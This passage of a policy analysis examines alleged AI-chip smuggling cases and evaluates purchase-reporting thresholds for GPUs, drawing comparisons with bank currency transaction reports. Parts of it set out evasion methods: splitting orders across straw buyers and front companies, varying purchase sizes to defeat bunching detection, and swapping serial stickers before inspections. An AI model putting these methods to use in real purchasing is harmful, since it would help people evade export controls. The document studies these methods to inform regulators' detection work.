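In October 2024 Hsu bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that each hold up to eight GPUs, for $10.8 million. He told Lenovo that they were for a US customer, but the real buyer was a company in Shenzhen. A courier collected them from Lenovo's distribution center in North Carolina and took them to New York, then flew them to Singapore and on to Hong Kong.

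Hsu next ordered 300 baseboards with 2,400 GPUs for $55.6 million. This time he named an AI company in Thailand as the end user. He and Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions, beginning with 32 baseboards. BIS agents detained that first shipment in Atlanta in February 2025.

Hsu had no reporting threshold to avoid, so the three transactions are not evidence of structuring. They do show that the timing of a report would depend on what the seller had to count. The first 32 baseboards delivered under the new order held about 256 GPUs. Even if Lenovo had added the 480 or so from October, its deliveries over 12 months would have totaled about 736 at that point. With a threshold of 1,000, Lenovo would not have had to report until a later delivery, unless the rule counted GPUs when the customer ordered them.

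A report on the full order would have stood out to anyone who looked into the buyer. *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (Dennis, 2026) quotes the US attorney in Houston as saying that Hao Global "had virtually no assets or resources". But a form that listed the paying account would have led back only to Hao Global. On January 15, 2025, a Hong Kong logistics company wired Hao Global $1.5 million, and two days later Hsu paid Lenovo the same amount as a deposit. Lenovo saw the second payment. A bank that handled both could have noticed the match, but might not have known the money was for GPUs.

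After the Atlanta shipment failed, Hsu turned to warehouses around New York. *Criminal Complaint* (O'Neill, 2025), written by a BIS agent, alleges that Fanyue Gong hired workers there to cover NVIDIA's labels with the name of a fake company, Sandkyan. Export papers then described the GPUs as adapters. Agents learned of one of the warehouses, in New Jersey, in May 2025 and removed more than $30 million of GPUs and other goods. Gong has pleaded not guilty.

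Hsu was apparently not the warehouse's only source. Agents found two shipping documents that named a Massachusetts retailer as the seller, and an invoice for 100 H200s that named an Australian company as the buyer. A central database of sales might have connected some of these purchases through the warehouse's address. But Hao Global arranged to collect its GPUs from Lenovo's distribution center, so Lenovo would have had to rely on Hsu for their destination. The address could also have linked unrelated customers of the logistics company.

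### A reseller in California

A reseller can hide a buyer more easily than a shell company can, because nobody expects a reseller to keep what it buys. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced the arrest of Greg Lui on October 1, 2026. Prosecutors allege that Lui used his company, EarthMade Computer, to smuggle more than $300 million of GPU servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024.

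*Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (Kovar, 2026) describes one transaction in which Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and arranged to ship them from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. An alleged co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China. The Justice Department did not name the manufacturer. If each server held eight GPUs, the order included 216 GPUs. At the same price per server, $300 million would buy about 1,070 servers, or roughly 8,500 GPUs.

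An order for 27 servers from a computer dealer would have looked ordinary. The dealer's yearly total might have been high, but honest dealers have high totals too. If the rule relied on resellers to report their own sales, EarthMade would have filed the most important report itself. Prosecutors allege that Lui and others were already submitting false documents about end users and destinations, so they might have put the same false information in that report.

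The payments to EarthMade might have been a better clue, but the manufacturer would not have seen them. Between January and October 2024, EarthMade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia. A shipping company would not normally need hundreds of AI servers for itself. A form that recorded only who paid the manufacturer would have listed EarthMade instead of the shipping companies.

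### Insiders at a server builder

The largest case involves people who allegedly hid the real customer from their own employer. The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes how Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the California AI server maker Supermicro, allegedly worked with Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. They allegedly directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers and prepared false records stating that it would use them itself. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Over a few weeks in April and May 2025 alone, the group allegedly diverted at least $510 million of servers to China.

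Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts and Liaw has pleaded not guilty, EconoTimes reports. Chang remains at large. Supermicro is not a defendant.

Supermicro could have correctly reported the date and quantity of every sale and still named the wrong end user. Even at $500,000 for a server with eight GPUs, $2.5 billion buys 40,000 GPUs, so a regulator would probably have noticed the purchases. But a very large order isn't necessarily suspicious if the buyer rents out computing power. In an updated indictment unsealed on December 8, 2026, prosecutors allege that a Chinese electronics executive who helped divert servers was working for Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore (Associated Press, *Chinese CEO Working on Behalf of Megaspeed Diverted Nvidia Chips to China*, 2026).

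The group had allegedly also prepared for inspections to check that the buyer had the servers. In August 2025 Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at an inspection. Prosecutors say the group had put out nonworking replicas after sending the real servers to China. That December, according to the indictment, a recording showed Sun and others using a hair dryer to swap serial-number stickers before a Commerce Department visit. Inspectors would therefore have needed to see the servers running, because checking stickers against the sale records would not have been enough.

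### A sale that fell through

Sellers' own checks have stopped some orders. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese national and two U.S. citizens charged with conspiring to smuggle*, Tommy Shad English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a California hardware company in October 2023, 600 of them containing chips that needed a licence for export to China. The order was purportedly for a company in Thailand. English signed a certificate that the servers were not going to China, and later paid more than $20 million toward the order. The seller was probably Supermicro, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

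Shortly before the compliance review, English asked the seller to add his two partners to the emails. The seller replied that one partner's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" that nobody from the Thai company was copied. The chip manufacturer then tried and failed to verify the Thai end user, and the sale was never completed. All three men are charged with conspiring to commit smuggling and export violations.

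The seller asked questions even though it had already received $20 million from the buyer. This is some evidence that sellers won't simply ignore anything that might lose them a large sale, although this seller also risked breaking the export rules if it went ahead. The important questions were about who would use the servers, and a form listing only the quantity and the Thai company's name would not have prompted them.

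In April 2024 English tried to order another 500 servers for a second Thai company, and that deal also failed. Because English placed both orders, a rule that added up orders by the person placing them as well as by the buyer, as the banks' rule does, would have linked them. A rule that added up orders only by buyer would have treated the two companies separately.

### How these purchases compare with a reporting threshold

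The table compares the purchases with a hypothetical threshold of 1,000 H100-equivalents. It assumes eight GPUs per server and $500,000 per server in the Supermicro case, and counts GPUs of unknown model as H100s. The Thai company's figure is a range because its servers may have held A100s instead.

| Buyer of record | Purchase | Approximate H100-equivalents | Above 1,000? |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Janford Realtor | All four known shipments | 260 | No |
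| Hao Global | Order for 300 baseboards | 2,400 | Yes, but not the first delivery |
| EarthMade | Order for 27 servers | 216 | No |
| EarthMade | All alleged purchases, 2023–24 | 8,500 | Yes, if someone adds them up |
| Southeast Asian company | All purchases, 2024–25 | 40,000 | Yes |
| First Thai company | 600 servers with restricted chips | 1,500 to 4,800 | Yes, but the sale failed |

A regulator with these reports would have learned that someone was buying a lot of computing power, but not who. In most of these cases, the buyer of record was a company that could plausibly order servers, and the false information was about the end user. A purchase report would rely on the same information from the buyer.

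The cases are much less useful for predicting how buyers would respond to a reporting threshold. Hsu could order 2,400 GPUs at once because a large order did not trigger a report. If it had, he might have ordered 800 from each of three sellers, or bought through three companies. He might also have placed the same order, if he expected his story about a Thai customer to satisfy both Lenovo and the regulator.

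Prosecutors can also charge only people investigators find, so the cases may overrepresent careless buyers. Investigators found several of these buyers because the GPUs had to leave the country. Agents detained the first shipment from Hsu's second order when he tried to export it, and the New Jersey warehouse held goods waiting to go abroad. Someone who bought the same GPUs for a building in Texas would not have to take them through customs or lie about their destination. They also would not be breaking export rules, so a tip about a warehouse full of GPUs might not lead to an investigation.

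New export rules could make US companies more useful as fronts. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips would need a licence for export to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer had its headquarters in the United States. The change covers the countries through which most of these groups allegedly sent their GPUs, so a smuggler who can no longer use a Thai company without a licence has more reason to find a US one.

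### Gaming cards from shops and strangers

Export restrictions also cover some gaming cards, such as NVIDIA's RTX 4090, which exceeds the total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 at which the controls on advanced chips begin. In August 2025 agents in California arrested Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang over exports by theirckompany, ALX Solutions. The Justice Department's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Federal Complaint Alleging They Illegally Shipped* values the chips they allegedly sent to China at tens of millions of dollars. Freifeld of Reuters reported that ALX had bought more than 200 H100s from Supermicro and declared end users in Singapore and Japan.

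US customs also checked an ALX shipment that contained both H100s and RTX 4090s (BBC's *Chinese nationals charged with exporting Nvidia AI chips to China*). The published accounts do not give the number of ALX's GPUs that were gaming cards. A US official could not find the customer named on one invoice, for more than $28.4 million, at its address in Singapore. The server cases involved the same kind of false end user.

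Other buyers collect gaming cards a few at a time. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET*, a 2025 film by the computer hardware channel Gamers Nexus, features a man who bought video cards in the United States, stripped them and shipped the GPUs to companies in China. He tested cards in his car on a battery-powered computer. Steve Burke, who presented the film, says in ChinaTalk's *How GPUs Get Smuggled to China* that the man found the cards through ordinary sales on Craigslist and Facebook Marketplace. One middleman Burke met in China ran a trading company more or less alone and had no particular interest in GPUs beyond the profit.

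The film is good evidence that this trade exists, but a few interviews can't establish its size, and there appears to be no reliable public count of the cards traded. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), about 3,000 RTX 4090s equal 1,000 H100s. One person buying ten a week would need nearly six years to collect that many, while twenty people buying at the same rate would need 15 weeks.

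A purchase report would reveal almost nothing about this trade, because the sellers are private individuals with one card each and no sale would come near any sensible reporting threshold. An online marketplace could add up one account's purchases, but it might not know whether a sale took place if the buyer paid in cash. Serial numbers would also help less, because a number printed on the card or its box can stay behind when someone removes the GPU from the card.

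During the shortage of 2020 to 2022, many shops limited each customer to one gaming card. Resellers got round the limits by using extra accounts, different delivery addresses and friends who bought for them. Some also used bots to order before other customers could. Counting online resale listings wouldn't measure how many cards they obtained this way, because customers who bought one card within the rules could also resell it at a profit.

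These resellers are better evidence than the smugglers of how GPU buyers react to a quantity limit, because only the resellers faced one. They split their purchases even though this meant extra work for each card. But the shops' limit stopped them from buying a second card, while a reporting threshold would let the sale go ahead, so a buyer with nothing to hide would have much less reason to split an order.

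## What it costs a buyer to stay under the line

A buyer who wants to stay hidden has to find enough people or companies willing to buy in their own names. The number needed depends heavily on how the rule adds up purchases.

### Five names or 1,112

Suppose a buyer wants *N* cards within a year, and a seller must file a report when sales under one name reach *T*. There are *S* sellers, who do not share records, and each restarts its count *W* times a year. One name can then buy *T* − 1 cards from each seller in each counting period without a report. The buyer therefore needs at least

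*N* / (*S* × *W* × (*T* − 1))

names, rounded up to a whole number.

Assume that a buyer wants 10,000 cards in a year and that each of 20 sellers reports anyone who buys 10 or more from it in a month. The buyer can get nine cards a month from each seller under one name without being reported, or 2,160 a year, so five names are enough. If the sellers pool their records and count purchases over the whole year, each name can buy only nine cards a year, and the buyer needs 1,112 names.

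A buyer who can wait longer needs fewer names. A buyer who wanted all the cards within one month could use only one of the twelve monthly counts and would need 56 names instead of five. With pooled records and yearly counts, a buyer who could wait three years would need 371 names instead of 1,112.

### The chance that one of them gives it away

Each extra straw buyer is another person who might talk or make a seller suspicious. If each has an independent 0.5% chance of exposing the scheme, the chance of exposure with *n* straw buyers is 1 − 0.995ⁿ. The 0.5% is only an illustration, because there appears to be no published estimate for straw buyers of GPUs.

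| How sellers count | Names needed for 10,000 cards | Chance of exposure |
|---|---:|---:|
| 20 separate sellers, monthly | 5 | 2.5% |
| 20 separate sellers, yearly | 56 | 24.5% |
| Pooled records, monthly | 93 | 37.3% |
| Pooled records, yearly | 1,112 | 99.6% |

The 99.6% figure assumes that each name's chance of exposing the scheme is independent of the others, which probably wouldn't be true if one recruiter ran everyone. Suppose nine recruiters in ten are careful, with a 0.1% chance of exposure per name, and the tenth is careless, with a 4.1% chance. The average is still 0.5%, but a careful recruiter with 1,112 names would have about a one-in-three chance of staying hidden, so the overall chance of exposure falls to about 70%. In the extreme case, where the names are all exposed together or not at all, the chance is 0.5% however many names there are.

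A recruiter who knows everyone involved is also a risk. If investigators have a 10% chance of finding him another way, such as through a tip from a former partner, the chance of exposure with five names rises from 2.5% to about 12%. With 1,112 names, the chance hardly changes.

The model's risk estimate for the five-name scheme is probably too low. Each person would have to buy about 2,000 cards in a year, and every seller would see the same few customers come back for nine cards month after month. Both schemes take at least 1,112 purchases if nobody buys more than nine cards at once. If each purchase added its own 0.05% risk, the chance of exposure with five names would be about 44%. Pooling records would still help, but by less than the table suggests.

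### Paying the helpers

On November 15, 2026, the online retailer Newegg was selling the RTX 5090, NVIDIA's fastest gaming card, from $6,599, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*. That is more than three times the list price. At $6,599 each, 10,000 cards would cost about $66 million.

If the buyer pays a straw buyer $500 for each purchase of nine cards, the fees for 1,112 purchases come to $556,000, or 0.8% of the hardware bill. The fee would have to reach about $5,900 per purchase to add 10%. For the next card down, the cheaper RTX 5080, the same $500 fee adds 2.8% at a price of $2,000 (Stockton, 2026, *Nvidia GeForce RTX 5080 prices hit $2,000*).

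Recruiting helpers might also cost money, on top of their pay. If recruitment cost $1,000 per name, which is also an assumption, the five-name scheme would cost $5,000 more and the 1,112-name scheme $1.1 million more. Even then, pay and recruitment together would add only about 2.5% to the larger scheme's hardware bill.

Ordinary price changes can cost a buyer much more than that. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics card prices had risen 35% in three months, which would add $23 million to a $66 million order. A buyer who spreads purchases over a year to stay under the line each month is exposed to such increases.

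TechSpot's figures also use the cheapest card in stock in each country, sometimes at only one retailer, so a bulk buyer would soon have to pay more. In September 2026, a buyer might have found no cards at that price. *Nvidia's RTX 5090 vanishes from online retail in the US*, from Tom's Hardware, describes third-party sellers asking as much as $9,500.

The next table uses the same assumptions for smaller and larger buyers. It leaves out the extra cost of recruitment.

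| Cards wanted | Names, separate sellers and monthly counts | Chance of exposure | Names, pooled records and yearly counts | Chance of exposure | Cost of cards | Straw buyers' fees |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.5% | 112 | 43% | $6.6 million | $56,000 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 2.5% | 1,112 | 99.6% | $66 million | $556,000 |
| 100,000 | 47 | 21% | 11,112 | nearly 100% | $660 million | $5.6 million |

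Someone who can spend $660 million on cards can easily pay helpers $5.6 million, so the fees would not stop even the largest buyer. Finding 11,112 people who will all keep quiet is much harder. A buyer who wants only 1,000 cards has a better-than-even chance of staying hidden under the strictest version of the rule.

### Servers instead of cards

Data-center GPUs usually come eight to a server, and a buyer would normally need companies rather than individuals to order them. In two of the smuggling cases, the servers averaged about $227,000 and $281,000. Assume a price of $300,000 per server, so that 10,000 GPUs would take 1,250 servers and cost $375 million. Assume also that only three sellers are suitable and that each front company has a 5% chance of exposing the scheme. That chance is ten times the figure for gaming cards, because a server builder may ask about power and cooling or try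 to verify the end user.

With a reporting line of ten GPUs, a company could buy one server without being reported, but not two. If the three sellers each kept a separate monthly count, the buyer would need 35 companies and would have an 83% chance of being exposed. If the sellers pooled their records and counted purchases over a year, the buyer would need 1,250 companies and would almost certainly fail.

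Most lines that governments have considered for data-center GPUs are far higher than ten. If the line were 1,000 GPUs, a company could buy 124 servers unreported, since the 125th would reach the line. Even with pooled records and a yearly count, 11 companies could then buy all 1,250 servers, with about a 43% chance of exposure. If each company charged $1 million for its help, their fees would add only 3% to the hardware bill.

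Under the same strict rule, a buyer of 1,000 GPUs would need two companies to avoid a report, and a buyer of 100,000 would need 101. If each of the three sellers kept its own count and restarted it every month, one company could buy up to 35,712 GPUs a year without a report. A high line spares nearly all ordinary customers, but it also lets a buyer avoid reports by splitting purchases among a few companies.

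### What 10,000 gaming cards could train

Whether this matters depends on what the buyer could do with the cards. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Blackwell architecture deep dive* lists the RTX 5090's top speed as 104.8 trillion 32-bit operations per second on its general-purpose cores. Developers usually train AI models on the chip's tensor cores, which specialise in the arithmetic those models use most. If the tensor cores run 16-bit operations at twice that speed, they can perform about 210 trillion per second.

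No training run keeps chips at top speed. The earlier estimate for H100s assumed 40% utilization, meaning that the run achieved 40% of the top speed. Avraham and colleagues' network of mostly consumer GPUs reached 63% of the efficiency of a data center, which suggests about 25% for gaming cards. Over 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, 10,000 cards would perform

10,000 × 210 trillion × 0.25 × 7.8 million ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations.

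If the cards worked together equally well, the total would be 4 × 10^23 with 1,000 cards and 4 × 10^25 with 100,000. The buyer could also train for longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the scaling since 2018 to longer training runs.

The compute used in a 2026 frontier run is harder to estimate because developers rarely publish these figures. The largest run in Epoch AI's records, for the 2025 model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations, more than a hundred times what the 10,000 cards could do. A commenter on the LessWrong post *my picture of the present in ai* estimated about 1.3 × 10^27 8-bit operations for the largest models of 2026, assuming three months on the equivalent of 200,000 H100s. The gaming cards could do about 0.3% of that.

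The gap is smaller for many other leading models. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure that it had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that set new performance benchmarks, with less than 10^26 operations. The 10,000 cards could do at least 4% of such a run in 90 days. Completing 10^26 operations in that time would take about 245,000 cards, costing $1.6 billion. To buy that many, the buyer would need 114 names with separate sellers and monthly counts, or more than 27,000 with pooled records and a yearly count.

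A final training run is also only part of the work of developing a model. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic's chief science officer Jared Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 operations, though he says it would still need a great deal of computing power for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A hidden buyer starting from nothing would need some of that computing power too, unless somebody else had published the methods.

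Better methods reduce the number of cards a buyer needs, and so the number of names needed to buy them while staying under the line. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, says much of the recent progress has come from better algorithms rather than more computing power, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended that rules for large developers start at 10^25 operations instead of 10^26.

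backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls the disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, because smaller, unmonitored groups of chips may soon be enough to be dangerous. In reply, Vladimir Nesov points out that Anthropic's largest models may have used more than 10^26. He guesses that the methods that became available in 2026 are worth about three times as much computing power, and that matching Anthropic's Fable 5.0 model with them would still take 10^26 operations.

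If a project that once took 10,000 cards needed only a third as many, a buyer under the strictest rule would need 371 names instead of 1,112, and the chance of exposure would fall from 99.6% to about 84%.

Gaming cards are also an expensive way to train a model at these prices. The B200, a data-center GPU, performs 2.25 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, according to *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series*. At 40% utilization, 73 servers with eight B200s each could match the 10,000 gaming cards. Assuming each server costs $500,000, they would cost about $36 million in total, compared with $66 million for the gaming cards, not including the computers to put them in.

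Epoch AI's figures for a very large data center run by Anthropic and Amazon work out to about $50,000 per H100-equivalent, including the building and power supply. At that rate, $66 million would pay for a complete site that matched the gaming cards' training capacity. So a buyer who chose gaming cards to avoid attention would lose far more on the hardware than on straw buyers' fees.

### A pile of buyers at nine cards

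Splitting also leaves a pattern in the sales. If a buyer gets 10,000 cards by buying as many as possible under each name without triggering a report, 1,111 names will finish the year with nine cards each and one will finish with a single card. A regulator could look for this pattern with bunching estimation, which Nershi used on cryptocurrency transactions.

The table shows how many buyers bought each number of cards in a year, using invented figures and a reporting threshold of ten cards. The second column includes only ordinary buyers. The third adds the 1,111 straw buyers, who bought nine cards each.

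| Cards bought in the year | Ordinary buyers | With straw buyers at nine cards | With straw buyers at varied amounts |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 6 | 640 | 640 | 862 |
| 7 | 560 | 560 | 782 |
| 8 | 500 | 500 | 722 |
| 9 | 440 | 1,551 | 662 |
| 10 | 390 | 390 | 390 |
| 11 | 350 | 350 | 350 |
| 12 | 310 | 310 | 310 |

Based on the counts for eight and ten cards in the third column, about 445 people should have bought nine. In fact, 1,551 did, far too many to be explained by chance, which would typically move the expected count by only about 20. An investigator who picked one of those 1,551 people at random would have a 72% chance of finding a straw buyer.

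As with CTRs, the reports alone would not be enough for this test. They cover only purchases of ten or more cards, and the last three rows are identical in every column. The regulator would also need to know how many buyers bought each smaller number of cards.

Real sales would be less smooth than these. Companies might often buy four or eight cards because that is how many fit in a machine. The regulator could compare the figures with sales from before the rule, but still couldn't tell from an excess of nine-card purchases why buyers had stopped there.

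A buyer can weaken the test by varying the amounts. In the last column, the straw buyers' totals are spread evenly from one card to nine, with about 222 people at each. The count at nine is then 662, which looks much less strange beside 722 at eight. The count still drops sharply between nine and ten, but an investigator who picked a name at random from those with nine cards would have only a one-in-three chance of finding a straw buyer.

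With this disguise, the buyer needs 2,000 names rather than 1,112, because the average straw buyer now gets five cards instead of nine. An average of three cards could make the pattern near the line even fainter, but the buyer would need 3,334 names. At one card each, the straw buyers would blend in with ordinary gamers, but the buyer would need 10,000 of them.

The test would work less well for servers, because large orders are too few to form a smooth pattern. Under a line of 1,000 GPUs, the 11-company scheme would add only ten buyers with exactly 124 servers each. An official with a list of the year's large orders could spot them without statistics, but only if the list included orders below the line.

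## Who reads the reports, and what they cost

Institutions filed 21.5 million CTRs in fiscal 2025, too many for anyone to read through, so investigators search them, usually for a name they already have. An official could read through a short list of large server orders.

### Looking up a suspect

Suppose a detective suspects the restaurant's owner of selling drugs. She enters his name and date of birth in FinCEN's portal and searches CTRs, SARs and other Bank Secrecy Act reports at once. A CTR might give her an account at a bank she didn't know he used, or the name of a stranger who deposits his cash. IRS investigators told GAO that a bank's own records may not name the depositor.

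FinCEN counted 464 agencies with access to its search tool in fiscal 2025, including regulators and national security agencies. They used it to run about 2.5 million searches, and federal agencies that have the data on their own systems ran another 61.4 million.

GAO surveyed all 327 law enforcement agencies that could search CTRs directly, and 60% replied. It estimates that 96% of agencies used CTRs between January 2021 and January 2024, and that 91% considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. About 47% searched them as a standard step in every case. These figures are high, though agencies with little interest in CTRs may have been less likely to reply.

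Few cases start with a CTR, though. From fiscal 2020 to 2022, about 35 IRS criminal cases a year did. Figures in IRS Criminal Investigation's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* imply that CTRs started about 1.1% of the investigations the agency opened in fiscal 2025. Other agencies rarely keep such counts. An estimated 67% used CTRs at least occasionally to identify the need for a new investigation, but many officials told GAO that this was not typical.

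Form 8300 reports, which shops and other ordinary businesses file, started even fewer investigations than CTRs, but businesses file far fewer of them. Relative to the number filed in fiscal 2025, a Form 8300 was about eight times as likely as a CTR to start an IRS investigation. This may be because large cash payments are more unusual at a shop than at a bank. The figures are too small to support strong conclusions, but they suggest that a seller's report can be useful even if the seller has no compliance department.

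A database of GPU sales would be useful for the same kind of search, such as looking up the address of a suspicious warehouse. But a regulator trying to find a hidden stockpile has no name or address to look up yet, and CTRs have seldom led investigators to people they weren't already looking for.

### Most reports stay unopened

Institutions filed about 167 million CTRs from fiscal 2014 to 2023, and agencies opened about 5.4% of them through FinCEN's portal in that period. Some agencies mostly use their own systems, so GAO also combined the portal's access records with theirs for fiscal 2023. That year, agencies opened about 4 million of the 167 million reports, less than 3%, through the portal or their own systems.

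These counts can overstate how much agencies use CTRs. The IRS's system records an access whenever an investigator loads a page that includes CTR information, even if she is looking at something else on the page. A user of FinCEN's portal can download 5,000 reports at once without reading any of them. The counts can also be too low. The portal's search results show part of each CTR, so an investigator who finds what she needs there leaves no access record. If she downloads a report and sends it to ten colleagues, that counts as one access.

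Even a perfect count would not settle how many CTRs banks should file, because nobody knows in advance which customers will become suspects. But some kinds of reports are predictably less likely to matter. In fiscal 2023, agencies opened 1.5% of the previous decade's CTRs involving gas stations, compared with 2.3% of all CTRs from that decade, but nearly 10% of those filed by money services businesses over the previous five years. GAO recommended that FinCEN use this kind of information to reduce the number of unused reports, either by raising the reporting threshold or exempting more customers, and FinCEN agreed.

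The IRS's criminal investigators objected that a higher reporting threshold would seriously harm their work, and most agencies GAO surveyed expected some harm to theirs. IRS Criminal Investigation's *IRS-CI data shows BSA filings are used in nearly all its investigations* (2026) reports that nearly half of the investigations the agency opened in fiscal 2025 had a main suspect with a CTR below $20,000. This shows that many suspects appear in small reports, but not how often those reports helped. Some of the suspects probably had larger CTRs too, and a search of small reports would also turn up many honest business owners.

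Investigators often have sources other than CTRs. GAO estimated that 90% of agencies could have used SARs if CTRs had been unavailable, and that 64% could have done so about as efficiently. GPU sales have no comparable reports, so an investigator would have to ask sellers for their invoices one by one. A central record might therefore add more to what the government already knows than CTRs do.

### Eight minutes or much longer

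FinCEN estimates that a CTR takes about eight minutes to file. GAO used FinCEN's 2020 figures to calculate an average cost of about $3.40 per report. The updated estimate in FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal; Comment Request* (2024) is $76.0 million for about 20.6 million reports, or $3.70 each. FinCEN assumes that tellers do 90% of the work, at about $25 an hour including benefits, and that compliance officers and managers do the rest.

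Three bank and credit union representatives thought FinCEN's cost estimate was reasonable. Others told GAO that a report cost them between $10 and $81, and that FinCEN had left out manual review and quality control. One said a branch manager's review alone could take 45 minutes. At the $49 an hour FinCEN uses for compliance officers, that review would cost about $37, ten times FinCEN's figure for the whole report. At $10 to $81 each, the CTRs filed in fiscal 2025 would have cost between $215 million and $1.7 billion in total. The true total is hard to estimate from a few interviews, particularly since the three largest filers produce nearly 30% of all CTRs and probably automate much of the work.

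Over ten years, agencies opened only about one CTR in 18 through the portal. Institutions therefore spent about $70 for each report opened, based on FinCEN's cost figure, or about $1,500 based on the highest bank estimate. Both amounts would be lower if they included reports that agencies opened only on their own systems.

A GPU report would probably take longer than eight minutes, because the seller would have to ask who will use the hardware and where. But the total cost would be small for the industry. If sellers filed 100,000 reports a year at $1,000 each, they would spend $100 million, while NVIDIA's data-center business alone took in $89.0 billion in one quarter of 2026. The cost would matter more to a small retailer. On an order of ten gaming cards worth $66,000, a $1,000 report would cost 1.5% of the price, which might be a large share of the retailer's profit.

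### Customers whom banks can exempt

Congress told the Treasury in 1994 to reduce the number of CTRs through exemptions. A bank does not have to report cash transactions by other banks or government bodies. It can also exempt companies listed on the major US stock exchanges and some of their subsidiaries, as well as customers who regularly withdraw cash to pay their employees. A private business such as a restaurant can qualify too, unless more than half of its revenue comes from certain activities, such as gambling, transferring money or selling cars.

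For most of these exemptions, the bank must file a form once and check every year that the customer still qualifies. A gas station that also sells lottery tickets and money transfers may well qualify, but the bank has to work out how much of its revenue comes from each. Large and regional banks generally told GAO that exempting a customer took more time, cost more and carried more legal risk than continuing to file. Automated reports cost little, and filing one unnecessarily doesn't break the rules, but wrongly exempting a customer can. Many smaller banks said few of their customers qualified.

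The exemption for listed companies covers few businesses. About 6,000 companies were listed on the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, while CTRs filed in fiscal 2023 named nearly 11 million business customers. Officials from the IRS, the Secret Service and Homeland Security Investigations supported exempting more low-risk cash businesses, such as well-established restaurants.

GPU sellers would face a similar choice if they had to decide for themselves which customers to exempt. A small distributor would probably find it safer to report a university than to document why it hadn't. The regulator could avoid this by publishing a list of exempt buyers for sellers to check.

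### Which GPU buyers to exempt

Cloud companies are obvious candidates for exemption because they buy large numbers of GPUs as part of their ordinary business. But exempting them would have a very different effect from exempting listed companies from currency transaction reports, since a few large firms buy a large share of all data-center GPUs. The regulator would lose relatively few reports, but those reports might cover most of the hardware.

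It would also make the cloud companies' customers harder to identify. Someone can rent 5,000 GPUs for a year without appearing in any sale record. In November 2026, the government restricted exports to data centers that provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, equal to about 760 H100s. Reports of cloud companies' purchases would not reveal who rents the GPUs, but they would at least show investigators which companies to ask.

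Hidden buyers could also pose as cloud providers to get an exemption, since a new company can call itself a cloud provider before it has any real customers. Prosecutors have linked the Supermicro scheme to a cloud company in Singapore. Shell companies would find it harder to qualify if the regulator exempted only cloud companies that had operated for several years and passed an inspection, though a hidden buyer could still acquire an established company.

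Universities are less likely to hide a large training project, because many people can see what a campus computing center does and university budgets are usually public. But a professor or purchasing officer could order GPUs through the university for an outside company. An established university might only need to file one yearly statement of what it bought and where it installed the hardware. Sellers would not have to file anything, and a suspicious regulator could still compare the university's total with the sellers' records.

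The November export rule already combines an exemption with a report. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), buyers with US headquarters don't need the new licence for chips sent to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. A trusted buyer avoids the delay of a licence, and the government still gets a record of the shipment.

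### Twenty reports in 100,000

Even with exemptions, a regulator might receive far more innocent reports than suspicious ones. In an example with invented numbers, sellers file 100,000 GPU reports a year, and 20 of them concern hidden buyers who are gathering computing power. The regulator's screening program flags 90% of those 20 reports and wrongly flags 2% of the rest.

| | Hidden buyers' reports | Other reports | Total |
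|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 18 | about 2,000 | about 2,018 |
| Not flagged | 2 | about 97,980 | about 97,982 |
| Total | 20 | 99,980 | 100,000 |

The program flags nearly all the hidden buyers' reports, but fewer than 1% of the reports it flags come from hidden buyers. An investigator checking the flagged reports in random order would typically clear more than a hundred innocent ones before reaching a hidden buyer's.

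A better catch rate would hardly help. If the program caught all 20, the regulator would gain two correct flags and still have 2,000 wrong ones. Lowering the error rate from 2% to 0.2% would remove about 1,800 wrong flags, and about one flag in 12 would then be correct. A second, equally accurate check on the flagged reports could do even better, leaving about 16 correct flags and 40 wrong ones, but only if the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Both might wrongly flag a small reseller with an odd customer list and a borrowed warehouse.

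Several reports may also concern the same buyer. If all 20 came from one woman's front companies, investigators would need to recognise only one to trace the rest through shared accounts and addresses. If she were the only hidden buyer, the program would almost certainly flag at least one of her reports, but investigators would still have to find it among the 2,000 innocent ones.

A detective who looks up a suspect's name has a much easier task, because she already has a reason to suspect him. The search might also return an innocent person with the same name, but she doesn't have to judge every other customer in the database.

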